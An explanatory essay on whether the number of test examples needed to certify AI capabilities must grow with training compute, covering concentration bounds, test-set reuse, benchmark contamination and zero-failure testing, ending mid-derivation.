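# Must the effort of evaluating AI capabilities grow with training compute?

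## What does it mean to certify a learned capability?

AI developers build a model by adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit a large body of examples. Nobody writes down in advance what the finished model will be able to do, so developers, regulators and outside researchers find out by testing it. This testing is called evaluation. Evaluators usually test the model on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, and report a score.

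Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If the effort of testing had to grow at the same rate, it would rise more than three-thousandfold in five years. The Information reported that Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said at a machine learning conference in July 2026 that evaluating a model could take longer than training it once models can work on a single task for weeks.

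Murty, Paradise and Sharma (2023) argue in *Pseudointelligence* that developing a model with more resources calls for more resources to evaluate it, a principle they label P2. Evaluation resources include both the number of examples and the complexity of the evaluators under consideration. Whether P2 holds, and how steeply evaluation would have to grow with training, depends on what the tester wants to certify. To certify here means to establish a stated claim about a model with a stated margin of error and a stated chance of being wrong.

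### The pseudointelligence framework

The framework takes its central idea from pseudorandomness, where a source is random enough for a given observer if that observer cannot tell it from a truly random one. Murty and colleagues give the example of two people who toss a coin to decide who goes first. The toss is fair if the caller has only eyesight, but not if the caller has sensors that measure the coin's initial motion and a computer fast enough to predict how it will land. By analogy, a claim that a model has some capability is meaningful only relative to a specified evaluator.

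Formally, a capability is a probability distribution μ over pairs of queries and responses. It determines which queries come up, how often, and which responses are acceptable. For addition, the queries might be random pairs of twenty-digit numbers, each with a single acceptable response, the sum. For summarising a text, μ would give probability to many acceptable responses. A model g maps queries to responses, possibly with some randomness.

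Two learners now work from separate samples of μ. One receives m samples and returns a model g from a class G of possible models. The other receives n different samples and returns an evaluator e from a class E of possible evaluators. The evaluator then questions the model for r rounds. This is black-box evaluation: the evaluator sees the model's responses and nothing of its inner workings, though it may choose each query in the light of earlier responses. At the end it accepts the model as the real capability or rejects it. How well it can tell the two apart is the *distinction*:

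$$\text{dist}_e(g,\mu) = \big|\Pr[e \text{ accepts } g] - \Pr[e \text{ accepts } \mu]\big|$$

The second term is the chance that the evaluator accepts a perfect respondent, one that answers by drawing from μ. Because this term is subtracted, an evaluator that treats all respondents alike has a distinction of zero, whether it accepts everyone or rejects each respondent with probability one half.

Suppose an evaluator of addition asks r random sums and accepts a model only if every answer is right. A perfect adder always passes. A model that gets 1% of sums wrong passes with probability 0.99 to the power r, so the evaluator's distinction is about 0.10 after ten questions, 0.63 after a hundred and above 0.9999 after a thousand. If the model's errors are exactly the sums with an unusually long run of carries, an evaluator that asks one such sum always catches the model, and its distinction is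 1. One question chosen this way is about as effective as a thousand random ones, provided that someone knows which sums to ask.

The full definition puts the two learners together. A model learner, with its class G and its m samples, is *pseudointelligent* with respect to the evaluator class and a set of capabilities if, for every capability μ in the set and every choice of ε and δ between 0 and 1,

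$$\Pr\big[\text{dist}_e(g,\mu) \le \varepsilon\big] \ge 1-\delta.$$

Here ε is the largest distinction that still counts as passing, and δ is the chance that an unlucky draw of samples spoils the result. The numbers m, n and r may all depend on ε and δ. The definition describes a training procedure and what it tends to produce. Certifying one finished model is a narrower problem, because g is fixed and only the test is random.

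Benchmarks and adversarial evaluation both fit into the framework. Murty and colleagues describe a benchmark as an evaluator that has memorised its n samples, picks one at random, puts the query to the model and accepts only the stored response. A model that has learned shallow shortcuts can pass this test without having the capability. In adversarial evaluation, the evaluator's learner also has access to a second model and keeps only the questions that model gets wrong. The framework requires the evaluator's samples to be independent of the model's, which is one reason Murty and colleagues reject claims that rest on a trained model grading itself.

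### What P2 compares

"Resources" covers several different things in the paper, and each has a counterpart on the other side.

| Resource | Building the model | Evaluating it |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | m examples of the capability | n separate examples |
| Expressivity | log\|G\|, the size of the model class | log\|E\|, the size of the evaluator class |
| Computation for learning | finding a good model in G | finding a good evaluator in E |
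| Computation per query | producing a response | choosing the next query and reaching a verdict |

The logarithm of a class's size is the number of bits needed to single out one member, so a class with 2^k members takes k bits. Murty and colleagues call this a naive measure. They note that evaluator classes still need measures of their own, although learning theory has finer ones for classes of models.

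The definition itself supports a good argument for P2. If the evaluator class stays fixed while developers search ever larger model classes with ever more computation, they may eventually find models that satisfy every evaluator in the class without having the capability. The statement "pseudointelligent with respect to E" would still be true, but it would be much weaker evidence of the capability. This argument doesn't establish how fast evaluation must grow or which row of the table must grow. Better evaluators might need more computation to choose each query but no additional samples. The paper proves no bound relating m to n and leaves that to future work, so P2 remains a recommendation. The definition is compatible with an n that grows in proportion to m, grows with the logarithm of m, or never grows.

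### Samples, classes and compute

Most results on testing assume *independent sampling*, which means that the tester draws each item at random from the same distribution, regardless of earlier draws, and that no item was used in making the model. Benchmarks often break the last condition because their questions leak into training data, and leaked questions test the model's memory.

Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, give a general form of the guarantee that a tester wants. A testing procedure meets it if, for every model in the class under consideration, the estimate lies within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. The *tolerance* ε is the largest acceptable error, and the *failure probability* δ is the largest acceptable chance of exceeding it. With ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, a reported accuracy of 87% comes from a procedure whose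 estimates fall within two percentage points of the true accuracy at least 95% of the time. (In the definition of pseudointelligence, ε instead limits the gap between two acceptance probabilities.) The *sample complexity* of the evaluation is the smallest number of interactions with the model needed to meet the guarantee.

A *model class* is the set of all models that a training procedure could return, such as those given by every setting of one network's parameters. Its richness matters because a rich class contains many models that agree on the examples seen so far but disagree elsewhere. For yes-or-no functions, the standard measure of richness is the *VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension*, written d, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way.

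For example, rules of the form "yes from some number upward" have d = 1. They can give a single number either label, depending on where the cutoff lies, but no such rule can label the smaller of two numbers yes and the larger no. Rules of the form "yes between two numbers" have d = 2, since none of them can label three numbers, in increasing order, yes, no, yes. Straight lines that divide a plane have d = 3.

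Labelling d inputs in every possible way takes 2^d different functions, so a finite class G has a VC dimension of at most log₂|G|. This bound links VC dimension to the expressivity row of the table and, loosely, to the size of a network. In pure mathematics, the number of parameters can be a very poor guide to VC dimension. The rule "yes where sin(θx) is positive", for example, has one parameter, θ, and an infinite VC dimension. On a real computer, however, each parameter occupies a fixed number of bits, so a yes-or-no network with N 16-bit parameters has a VC dimension of at most 16N. The number of training examples that guarantees successful learning in the worst case grows in proportion to the VC dimension.

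*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations spent on training. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, derive the usual estimate in three steps. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the forward pass, in which the model computes its prediction, costs about 2N operations, where N is the number of parameters in use. The backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter, costs about twice as much, or 4N. That makes 6N per token, and over D tokens of training data

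$$C \approx 6ND.$$

For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. A more detailed calculation that accounts for the length of the training texts gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, a difference of about 6%. In models that activate only some of their parameters for each token, N counts only the active parameters.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) use the same formula to decide which models fall under parts of the EU's AI Act. The Commission calculates 7.5 × 10²² operations for a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. It excludes computation used purely for diagnostics, such as model evaluations, so the two sides of P2 are counted separately. Evaluation effort is also broader than computation. It includes test examples, reference answers, repeated runs and the work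 of building evaluators.

The same compute can buy a larger model or more training data. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) predicted that the compute budget for Gopher, a large language model of the time, would have been better spent on a model a quarter of the size trained on four times as many tokens. The researchers then trained such a model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens.

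More training compute can mean more parameters, which enlarge the model class and raise the ceiling on d, or more data, which increases m. If developers split a fivefold yearly increase in compute evenly between the two, each would grow about 2.2-fold a year, or 56-fold over five years, while compute grew more than 3,000-fold. The number of test examples would therefore grow far more slowly under a rule that tied it to model size than under one that tied it to compute. Erben and colleagues point out that training compute has also become a less reliable guide to what a model can do, partly because newer models gain from *inference compute*, the computation a model uses to answer.

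### Five kinds of claim

A score of 95% can support claims of very different strength. *Position* (2025), a paper that calls for a theory of capability in AI evaluation, argues that evaluations treat scores as measurements of capability without specifying what "capability" means. Wu and colleagues offer a way to specify it. The tester fixes a family of tasks and a judge that scores each response, then states which summary of the model's results across the family the claim is about. That choice largely determines how the effort needed for certification changes as training compute grows, and this relationship is not the same for all five claims below.

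Most benchmarks support a claim about average accuracy, which is the share of questions from a fixed distribution that the model answers correctly, within a fixed margin. For example, the claim might be that a model correctly answers between 93% and 97% of random twenty-digit sums. This allows for errors but doesn't specify which sums the model gets wrong.

A bank that uses a model for a million additions a day would want to know that the model errs less than once in ten million additions. This error rate is still an average, but a margin of two percentage points is useless when the rate is so low. The margin has to shrink along with the rate that the tester wants to certify, and it has to keep shrinking if users expect fewer errors from each new generation of models.

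Averages also hide variation between settings. If a medical model is right in 99% of cases at nine hospitals and 59% at a tenth, and each hospital has the same number of patients, the model is right in 95% of cases overall. Wu and colleagues define the *risk profile* as the list of a model's average errors, one for each setting. Certifying the profile requires every entry to be within the tolerance at the same time, with a single failure probability for the whole list. A tester may instead care only about the worst entry, called the worst-case risk.

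When people say that a model "can add", they often mean that it is correct on every input. Wu and colleagues capture this by treating each pair of numbers as a separate task, so a worst-case risk of zero means that every sum is right. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026), in *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, define what it would take to establish such a claim from examples. A *certificate* is a set of labelled examples that fits the intended function and no other function in a given class. Suppose the intended rule is "yes from 40 upward" on the whole numbers from 1 to 100, and the class contains only rules that switch between no and yes at a single point. Then 39 labelled "no" and 40 labelled "yes" together form a certificate. A wider class might contain other rules that fit those two examples, so the size of a certificate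 depends on the class as well as the function.

Correctness on every input is a much stronger requirement than a very low error rate. There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of 32-bit numbers, so a model that errs on one pair in a billion gets about 18 billion wrong. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis therefore distinguish two measures of approximate correctness: the share of inputs on which a model fails and the absolute number of such inputs.

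Safety testers often need to know the most a model can do. A model's typical score under one standard prompt is little help in judging whether it could help someone build a biological weapon. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records how developers try to bring out a model's best performance. In some virology tests they count a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds, and in some hacking challenges they allow twelve attempts. They also let the model reason for longer, give it a code editor and a terminal, rewrite prompts after studying its failures, and test variants trained to help without refusing. One success under any of these conditions shows that the model can do the task. Repeated failures are harder to interpret, because another prompt, a better tool or more inference compute might have changed the result. A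 claim that a model cannot do something therefore has to cover different ways of using the model as well as different questions.

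## How many test examples certify a fixed level of accuracy?

If a tester draws examples independently from the distribution that the accuracy claim is about, the number needed to certify a model's average accuracy within a fixed margin depends only on that margin and on the acceptable chance that the estimate falls outside it. A model trained with a thousand times more compute than its predecessor therefore needs no more test examples.

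### Hoeffding's bound

Suppose that a model answers a share p of all questions in some distribution correctly. A tester draws n questions independently and scores each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The average score, p̂, varies from one draw of questions to the next. Hoeffding's bound, a standard result in probability theory, limits how often it lands far from p:

$$\Pr\big[|\hat p-p|>\varepsilon\big]\le 2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

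The proof is short. Write X₁, …, Xₙ for the individual scores. For p̂ to exceed p by ε, the differences Xᵢ − p must add up to at least nε. Equivalently, for any positive number s, the exponential of s times that sum must reach e^(snε). A quantity that is never negative reaches a given level with probability at most its mean divided by that level. Because the scores are independent, the mean of the exponential is a product of n factors, one per question, and each factor is at most e^(s²/8) because scores lie between 0 and 1. Hence

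$$\Pr[\hat p-p\ge\varepsilon]\le e^{\,ns^2/8-sn\varepsilon}.$$

Choosing s = 4ε makes the right-hand side as small as possible, namely e^(−2ε²n). The same argument covers scores that are too low, which accounts for the factor of 2. Setting the bound equal to the failure probability δ and solving for n gives

$$n=\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For a tolerance of two percentage points and 95% confidence, ln(2/0.05) is about 3.689 and 2ε² is 0.0008, so n is 4,612 after rounding up.

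The proof assumes only that the scores are independent and lie between 0 and 1. The number of examples needed therefore does not depend on the model's parameter count, training data or training compute, and 4,612 examples suffice whether the model has a million parameters or a trillion. Wu and colleagues also observe that testing on independent samples requires no assumption about the model's structure.

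The number of examples needed depends much more on the tolerance than on the confidence level. Halving the tolerance from two points to one quadruples the number, to 18,445. At a two-point tolerance, cutting the failure probability from one in twenty to one in a million also takes about 18,000 examples. MMLU, a widely used benchmark of college-level multiple-choice questions, has 14,042 items. If these were independent draws from the distribution of interest, any model's score on them would be within about 1.15 points of its true accuracy, with 95% confidence.

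Hoeffding's bound is somewhat cautious. The least favourable case is a model that is right half the time, and a normal approximation puts the requirement there at about 2,400 examples rather than 4,612. Without further assumptions, however, no method can do fundamentally better. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cer-Eval*, prove upper and lower bounds that both grow as

$$\frac{\ln(1/\delta)+\ln\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

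The small extra term is needed so that evaluators can check results along the way and stop early. Neither bound depends on model size.

### Why training data give a weaker guarantee

Developers already know how well a model does on its training examples, which usually far outnumber the test examples. Those scores are much harder to interpret than test scores, because training selects a model for doing well on these examples.

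If a thousand people each try to predict ten coin tosses, the chance that at least one of them gets all ten right is about 62%. Anyone who does so still has no ability to predict tosses, and will do no better than the others on the next ten. The perfect record would have been impressive if someone had named that person before the first toss.

A guarantee based on training data therefore has to hold for every model that training might have returned. For a finite class G, the chance that some model's training score is off by more than ε is at most the sum of the chances for the individual models. With m training examples, that sum is at most 2|G|e^(−2ε²m), so it is enough to have

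$$m=\frac{\ln|G|+\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

The new term, ln|G|, can be very large. A network that answers yes or no and has a billion 16-bit parameters has up to 2^(16 billion) possible settings, so the formula requires about 14 trillion examples for the same tolerance and confidence. A finer analysis replaces ln|G| with a multiple of the VC dimension d, and the required number of examples then grows in proportion to d/ε² when d is large. Larger networks usually have a larger d, so the number of examples needed for this kind of guarantee tends to grow with the scale of training.

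A fresh test set avoids the extra term because the tester draws the examples after training has ended. The test then concerns only one model, however many others training might have produced. This is like naming the person in the coin example before the coins are flipped.

For language models, guarantees from training data have improved but remain loose. Tokens in a text aren't independent, and treating whole documents as the examples leaves too few of them, since modern models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, work token by token instead. They compare a model's average loss on its training tokens with the average loss it would have if someone redrew each token in the same context. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave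 to the actual token, measured in nats. Their bound depends mainly on a complexity term,

$$\mathcal C\approx\frac{N}{D}\,b\ln 2,$$

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and b the number of bits per parameter after compression. The product Nb ln 2 plays the part of ln|G|, and D plays the part of m. If developers follow the Chinchilla recipe of about twenty tokens per parameter, N/D stays constant as models grow.

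Finzi and colleagues calculate that, with three bits per parameter and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the gap is at most about 1.8 nats per token. Random guessing has a loss of about 11 nats, so the bound guarantees that the model does better than guessing. But the training loss is only about 2 nats, and a gap of 1.8 would mean that on new text the model typically gives the correct token about a sixth of the probability it gave in training.

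The bound tightens with scale. Finzi and colleagues tested the Pythia models, an open family with up to 12 billion parameters, leaving out the largest because its compression failed. They found that the loss varied less from token to token in larger models and that compression harmed those models less. They also estimate that the information a model takes in from its training data grows only about as fast as the square root of D, which would make complexity per token fall. A larger model class therefore doesn't always weaken a guarantee, because developers enlarge the training set along with the model. Still, the guarantee covers only the prediction of the next token in existing text, so it can't certify that a model answers 87% of medical questions correctly.

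### Testing many models on the same examples

Testers rarely build a new test set for every model. If developers have fixed all the models before the tester draws the examples, sharing one set costs very little. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, set out the calculation. Each model's score misses by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(−2ε²n), so the chance that at least one of k scores misses is at most k times as large. This step, the *union bound*, gives

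$$n=\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

The Pythia family includes 2,464 checkpoints (copies saved during training), 154 for each of 16 models. Certifying the accuracy of all of them to within two percentage points, with a 5% chance that any score is off by more, takes about 14,400 examples, roughly three times the number for a single model. A million models would take about 21,900. If the number of candidate models grew fivefold a year, as training compute has, the test set would need only about 2,000 more examples each year.

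The saving applies to questions and reference answers but not to computation, because each checkpoint still has to answer every question. The Pythia test would involve more than 35 million answers. A better method also cannot remove the logarithm entirely. Blum and Hardt prove that in the worst case the error in identifying the best score is at least on the order of √(ln k/n), even when all the models are fixed in advance.

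### Choosing the next model after seeing the scores

In practice, developers look at the scores, change the model and test again on the same questions. The later models depend on the test set, so the union bound over k fixed models no longer applies.

Blum and Hardt describe an attack that inflates a score by reusing the test. A test has n yes-or-no questions with hidden answers. An attacker who knows nothing about the subject submits k lists of random answers, keeps those that score at least 50%, and then answers each question by majority vote among the lists kept. Each of these lists tends to beat chance by on the order of 1/√n, and the vote combines these small advantages. The final list beats 50% by on the order of √(k/n), but the same procedure would score 50% on new questions. To keep this error below ε, n has to grow in proportion to k/ε², which is no better than using a fresh test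 set for each model. Feldman and Hardt (2019) prove in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that the worst-case error shrinks as the number of possible answers per question rises.

This can happen without cheating. In *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues simulated an analyst who looks for useful attributes in data that contain none. They generated 20,000 data points, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random yes-or-no label, and split them into a training set and a holdout, which is a test set kept apart from training. The analyst selected attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves and combined them into a classifier. With 500 attributes, the classifier scored over 63% on the holdout, although no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%.

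The tester can limit the damage by revealing less about the test set. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues showed in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) that n examples can support accurate estimates of a number of averages exponential in n, even if an analyst chooses each average after seeing earlier results. They used *differential privacy*, which adds randomness so that replacing any one example barely changes the probability of any output. The method that achieves this is too slow to be practical because its running time grows with the number of possible data points. A simpler method adds independent noise to each of k scores, but it needs a test set that grows roughly as √k. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can do much better if it must answer every query.

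*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes an algorithm, Thresholdout, that avoids this limit by returning holdout scores less often. Thresholdout compares a model's average scores on the training data and the holdout. If the two are close, it returns the training score, and the analyst learns only that the holdout roughly agrees. If they are far apart, it returns the holdout score with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. The required number of examples grows only logarithmically with the number of queries, as long as few of them draw on the budget. In the simulation with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false 63%.

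Blum and Hardt's Ladder, designed for leaderboards, publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. Scores between 0 and 1 can improve by that margin only a limited number of times, so there are relatively few possible histories of the leaderboard. A union bound over all the models that could appear in those histories therefore covers every adaptive choice. The resulting error is on the order of (ln k/n)^(1/3), but the guarantee applies only to the best score so far, not to the score of each submission.

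The logarithm is multiplied by a large constant. For 2,464 adaptively chosen models, with the same tolerance and failure probability as before, the Ladder's proved bound is about six million examples even with the best choice of margin, over 400 times the number for models fixed in advance. The bound is pessimistic, though. When Blum and Hardt simulated their attack on a test with 4,000 labels, a version of the Ladder that sets the margin automatically kept the error small, while scores on the ordinary leaderboard became badly inflated.

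A single quantity connects these results: how much information about the test set can reach the choice of model. Dwork and colleagues point out that if B bits can describe everything an analyst has learned from earlier tests, there are at most 2^B possible outcomes, and a union bound over them gives

$$n=\frac{B\ln 2+\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

At a tolerance of two points, each bit of B adds about 870 examples. B is 0 for a fresh test and about 11 for a choice among 2,464 fixed models. If the test examples may influence every bit of a network with a billion 16-bit parameters, B is 16 billion and the formula again gives 14 trillion examples. Model size therefore matters to the extent that test information can enter the model. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) recounts a related proposal by Arora and Zhang to measure overfitting by the length of the description needed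 to convey a model to a referee who knows the field but has seen nothing that could have leaked from the test.

### What replications found

Statisticians advise keeping a test set locked away, but machine learning researchers compete on the same public test sets for years, as *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) and many earlier critics have discussed. Researchers built new test sets to measure the effect of this reuse and found that it did far less harm than it could have. The worst-case results suggest that it should have made the scores meaningless.

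*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) repeated the original procedures for collecting two image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and retested a wide range of models on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. With 10,000 new ImageNet images, random sampling could explain only about one point of the drop. The rest could have come from years of tuning to the old images or from some difference between the old and new images.

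The pattern across models suggests that the new images, rather than tuning on the old test sets, caused the drop in accuracy. Later models lost less than earlier ones, even though they had gone through more rounds of tuning. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a much older method fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. Each point gained on the original test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test, and the order of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues also recovered the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of their candidate images.

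Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) also found little evidence of substantial overfitting in over one hundred competitions on the platform Kaggle, where participants repeatedly see a public ranking but a separate test set, used once, decides the result. Miller (2022), in *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, rebuilt the test set of SQuAD, a reading comprehension benchmark, and found no evidence of substantial overfitting.

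One explanation, from Blum and Hardt, is that developers who respond only to clear improvements over the previous best are, in effect, running the Ladder themselves. Another, suggested by a more recent experiment, is that ordinary tuning extracts very little information from the test set. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026), Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert trained 36,000 models on five small image and language benchmarks. In each run they tried thirty combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, and picked the best either by test score or by score on separate validation data. Picking by test score inflated accuracy on every benchmark, but the effect was often small compared with the variation between random splits of the data, and rankings barely changed when all models were tuned the same way. A choice among thirty options carries at most about five bits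 of information. By contrast, when they trained the same kinds of model directly on the test examples, accuracy rose to between 98.9% and 100%.

This reassuring record may not carry over to current language model benchmarks, which often report many scores at once. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, study leaderboards where users can weight several criteria as they like. A submission far from the best overall may still be the best under some weighting, which means many more submissions reveal something about the test set. The number of examples needed grows as log k when the number of criteria is fixed, but rises to the order of √k once the number of criteria is a large enough multiple of log k.

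Allouah and Duchi also attacked snapshots of four language model benchmarks with five to ten criteria each. They submitted thousands of random rules for choosing which of two models should answer each prompt, then combined the rules by majority vote. When the leaderboard revealed the scores of every submission that no earlier one had beaten on all criteria, the attacker came first on the reused questions but not on held-out questions in 95% of trials, averaged over the benchmarks. When it revealed only new records in the overall score, this happened in 49% of trials. These attacks were deliberate, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development leads to the same problem.

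Rankings also held up better than accuracy figures in the replications. In an article for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems about his book, Hardt writes that the order of models often carries over from one dataset to another, while accuracy figures do not, even when the datasets are similar. A buyer choosing between two models may need only the ranking, but certifying that a model is 87% accurate requires an accuracy figure, which applies only to the distribution the test examples were drawn from.

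### When test questions leak into training

Contamination, the leakage of test questions into training data, exposes a model to the test more directly than repeated scoring does. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) notes that people sometimes contaminate a model deliberately to manipulate its benchmark results. But contamination can also happen by accident, because developers train language models on vast collections of web text, and popular benchmarks are on the web. Hiding the answers from the people who tune a model doesn't help if the answers were already in its training data.

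*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined 20 benchmarks and found that some base models, which have had only the initial training on large amounts of text, could reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. Giving those items zero credit substantially lowered some models' scores and changed the models' ranking.

Leakage violates the assumption behind Hoeffding's bound, and a larger sample from the same leaked pool does not fix the problem. Suppose a model answers 70% of new questions correctly, 20% of a benchmark has leaked, and the model gets every leaked question right. Its expected score is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 100% = 76%. With more questions from that benchmark, the score converges to 76%, which is six points above the model's accuracy on new questions.

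If testers can identify the leaked questions, they can drop them. At a leakage rate of 20%, a benchmark needs 5,765 questions to leave 4,612 clean ones. The result is valid for the whole benchmark only if the leaked questions were no easier or harder than the rest. Giving leaked questions zero credit is a harsher correction, which in the example would score the model at 56%, well below its true accuracy. To compare models, Hardt recommends fine-tuning each one on the same task-specific data before the test, so that all have had similar preparation. This makes the ranking fairer but doesn't measure how accurate the original models were.

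New questions, written after training has ended, restore independence. The tester needs 4,612 of them for the next model and, if they leak, another 4,612 for the one after that. This work recurs with each generation but doesn't grow with training compute. Matching the new questions to the old distribution is harder. Recht and colleagues followed the original ImageNet procedure as closely as they could, and models still scored at least 11 points lower on the new test than on the original.

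## What if the standard rises as models improve?

A fixed number of test examples is enough only while the required margin stays the same. If each generation of models must meet a lower error rate than the last, evaluators need more examples each time.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a tester wants to show that a model errs on fewer than a share ε of questions. The simplest test draws n questions independently and passes the model only if every answer is right. If the true error rate is ε or more, each answer is right with probability at most 1 − ε, so the model passes with probability at most (1 − ε)^n. Setting this equal to the failure probability δ and solving for n gives

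$$n=\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{-\ln(1-\varepsilon)}\approx\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is almost exactly 3, so the tester needs about 3 divided by the error rate in tests, all passed without an error. The exact formula gives 299 tests for an error rate below 1% and 2,995 for one below 0.1%. The bank that wants fewer than one error in ten million additions needs about 30 million tests. A computer can produce and check that many sums, but no one could write 30 million medical questions with reliable answers.

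Hoeffding's bound would require about 15,000 clean answers to support the first of these claims, because it also has to cover models that are right half the time. The number of tests grows as 1/ε under the zero-failure rule, compared with 1/ε² under Hoeffding's bound.

A test that allows no wrong answers needs the fewest questions, but good models often fail it. A model with a true error rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of answering all 299 questions correctly. The tester can allow one wrong answer by asking 473 questions, or two by asking 628. To give this model an 80% chance of passing, the tester needs to ask about 1,940 questions and allow twelve wrong answers. The number of questions still grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε in all these cases.

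A better model doesn't require a stricter standard. A buyer who accepts fewer than one error in a hundred can use the same 299-question test for every generation of models, and better models will pass it more often. The standard tends to rise because people use better models more and give them longer tasks. If a hospital sends a model ten times as many queries and wants no more mistakes in total, the acceptable error rate falls to a tenth and the test needs ten times as many questions.

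Longer tasks have a similar effect. Suppose a task has a hundred steps, any wrong step ruins it, and steps fail independently. To complete 95% of such tasks, a model can err on only about one step in 2,000, and certifying that takes about 5,800 steps without an error. Testing whole tasks takes about as much work, because the tester needs 59 tasks without an error, which contain 5,900 steps.

### Telling two strong models apart

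Comparing models also takes more questions as their errors become rarer. Suppose a tester gives two models separate random sets of questions and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the models err on 20% and 10% of questions, the tester needs about 200 questions per model. At error rates of 2% and 1%, the number rises to about 2,300, and at 0.2% and 0.1%, to about 23,500.

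Giving both models the same questions can reduce the number needed, because the tester then has to look only at questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. In the best case, the better model never fails where the weaker one succeeds, and about 790 shared questions can distinguish error rates of 2% and 1%. If the two models' errors are unrelated, sharing questions reduces the number needed by almost nothing. In both cases, if both error rates fall tenfold, the tester needs about ten times as many questions.

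Some leading models already score too close together for a test of several hundred questions to separate them reliably. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 short questions chosen to be easy for people. The top two, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, scored 97.8% and 97.3% on a single try, each with a margin of error of 1.5 points. Reliably detecting a true gap of half a point between them would take about 15,000 separate questions per model.

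Tests of agents, which carry out tasks by using software, are often much smaller. *CFAgentBench* (Srivastava, 2026) ran three models on 40 construction-finance tasks, but the margins of error were too wide to rank them. The planned set of 569 tasks would narrow the margin to about four points.

### From training compute to test examples

Suppose that a model's error rate falls as a power of its training compute, so that ε is proportional to C^(−a). The zero-failure rule then gives

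$$n\propto\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\propto C^{a}.$$

If the exponent is 0.3, the error rate halves with every tenfold increase in compute, but if it is 0.1, halving the error rate takes a thousandfold increase. The table starts with a model that has a 1% error rate, which takes 299 error-free tests to certify at 95% confidence, and shows the effect of multiplying its training compute by a thousand. The last column assumes that compute grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates.

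| Exponent a | New error rate | Clean tests needed | Growth in tests | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50% | about 600 | 2 times | 1.2 times |
| 0.3 | 0.13% | about 2,400 | 8 times | 1.6 times |
| 1 | 0.001% | about 300,000 | 1,000 times | 5 times |

The exponents in the table are illustrative, not measured. The best-known scaling laws describe loss rather than the share of tasks a model gets wrong. Levi (2026) notes in *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* that the loss of deep networks often follows a predictable power law in the amount of data or the number of parameters. But an exponent for loss can't simply be substituted for a.

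Suppose a model predicts a number, and its answer counts as wrong if it is off by more than a fixed amount. If its errors follow a bell curve whose standard deviation is half that amount, about 4.6% of its answers are wrong. Halving the average squared error, a common measure of loss, cuts that share roughly tenfold, to about 0.5%. But if a small group of questions remains beyond the model's ability, its loss can keep falling on the others while its failure rate barely changes.

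Kelly and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of a similar exponent for inference compute. They ran the same models at low and high reasoning effort and recorded how many tokens of reasoning each model produced. GPT-6.2 Astra went from an average of 14 tokens to 204, and its single-try error rate fell from 5.1% to 2.2%, which gives an exponent of about 0.3. The exponent is about 0.13 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and about zero for Gemini 4 Neon, which didn't improve with twelve times as much reasoning. Each estimate rests on only two points and ignores the compute used to read the question. Still, error rates can fall without additional training, and certifying a lower rate takes more tests.

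### Training examples against test examples

Learning theory offers another way to compare the two sides. What follows is a calculation from standard bounds, not a measured result. Take a class of yes-or-no functions with VC dimension d, and suppose it contains a perfect rule. A learner that fits m training examples then reaches an error rate of order d/m, leaving out logarithmic factors. Putting this error rate into the zero-failure rule gives

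$$n\approx\ln(1/\delta)\,\frac{m}{d}.$$

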